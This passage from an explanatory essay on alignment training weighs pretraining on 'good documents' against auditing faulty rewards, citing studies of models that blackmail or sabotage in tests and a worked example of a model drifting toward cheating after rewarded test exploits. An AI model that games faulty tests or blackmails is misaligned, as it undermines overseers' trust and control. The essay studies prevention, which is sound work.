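Li and colleagues warn that the advantage from adding documents might not last through reasoning training with much more compute. In their experiment, they held the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually caught up with the version that also used documents. Both were close to zero misconduct by then, so the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

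Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reply that the company has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. Those models are much closer to the frontier, and Opus 4.5 did not blackmail or sabotage in the original tests. But Anthropic changed other training data, tasks and rewards at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the documents. The researchers also say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

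### Dividing the budget

Good documents are probably worth including on any of the three views, because adding them late in training costs little. A developer who gives the selection view only a 20 percent chance could still reasonably train on a few hundred million tokens of them. The main drawbacks are the work of writing good documents and a possible loss of ability. In Tice and colleagues' tests, average performance on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though they expect better data mixtures to reduce the loss.

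The quality of the explanations seems to matter more than the number of examples. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gave users careful advice about ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the agent tests as 85 million tokens of examples much closer to the tests, and generalized better. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to reinterpret a rule as permission for harm. Such reasoning appeared in 20 percent of cases with rules alone, 12 percent with more detailed rules, and 2 percent with explanations.

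Even if the selection view is right, a developer should not fund documents by spending less on finding faulty rewards. In the earlier example, an honest character exploits a faulty test 1 percent of the time and a cheat does so 80 percent of the time. Suppose good documents reduce the cheat's initial probability from 5 to 0.5 percent. After one rewarded exploit, that probability is 29 percent, compared with 81 percent without the documents. After a second, it is 97 percent, so the documents delay the shift toward the cheat by about one exploit.

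Pretraining interventions help more if they also make the model less likely to discover exploits. With 64 rollouts on each of 1,000 faulty tasks, a model that tries an exploit in 1 percent of rollouts would find one on about 474 tasks. At 0.1 percent, it would find one on about 62. The lower rate gives a monitoring team more time to find and remove the faulty tasks before cheating becomes common, but it doesn't remove the reward for cheating.

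The largest share of the budget should therefore go to checking rewards and environments, with a smaller share for documents and for a steady proportion of character training during reinforcement learning. The KL penalty could supplement this on conversations that reveal character, under the narrow conditions discussed earlier. Developers could safely move some of the money from auditing to pretraining if longer experiments showed that good documents prevented cheating even when thousands of tasks rewarded it, but OpenAI's results so far don't support doing that.
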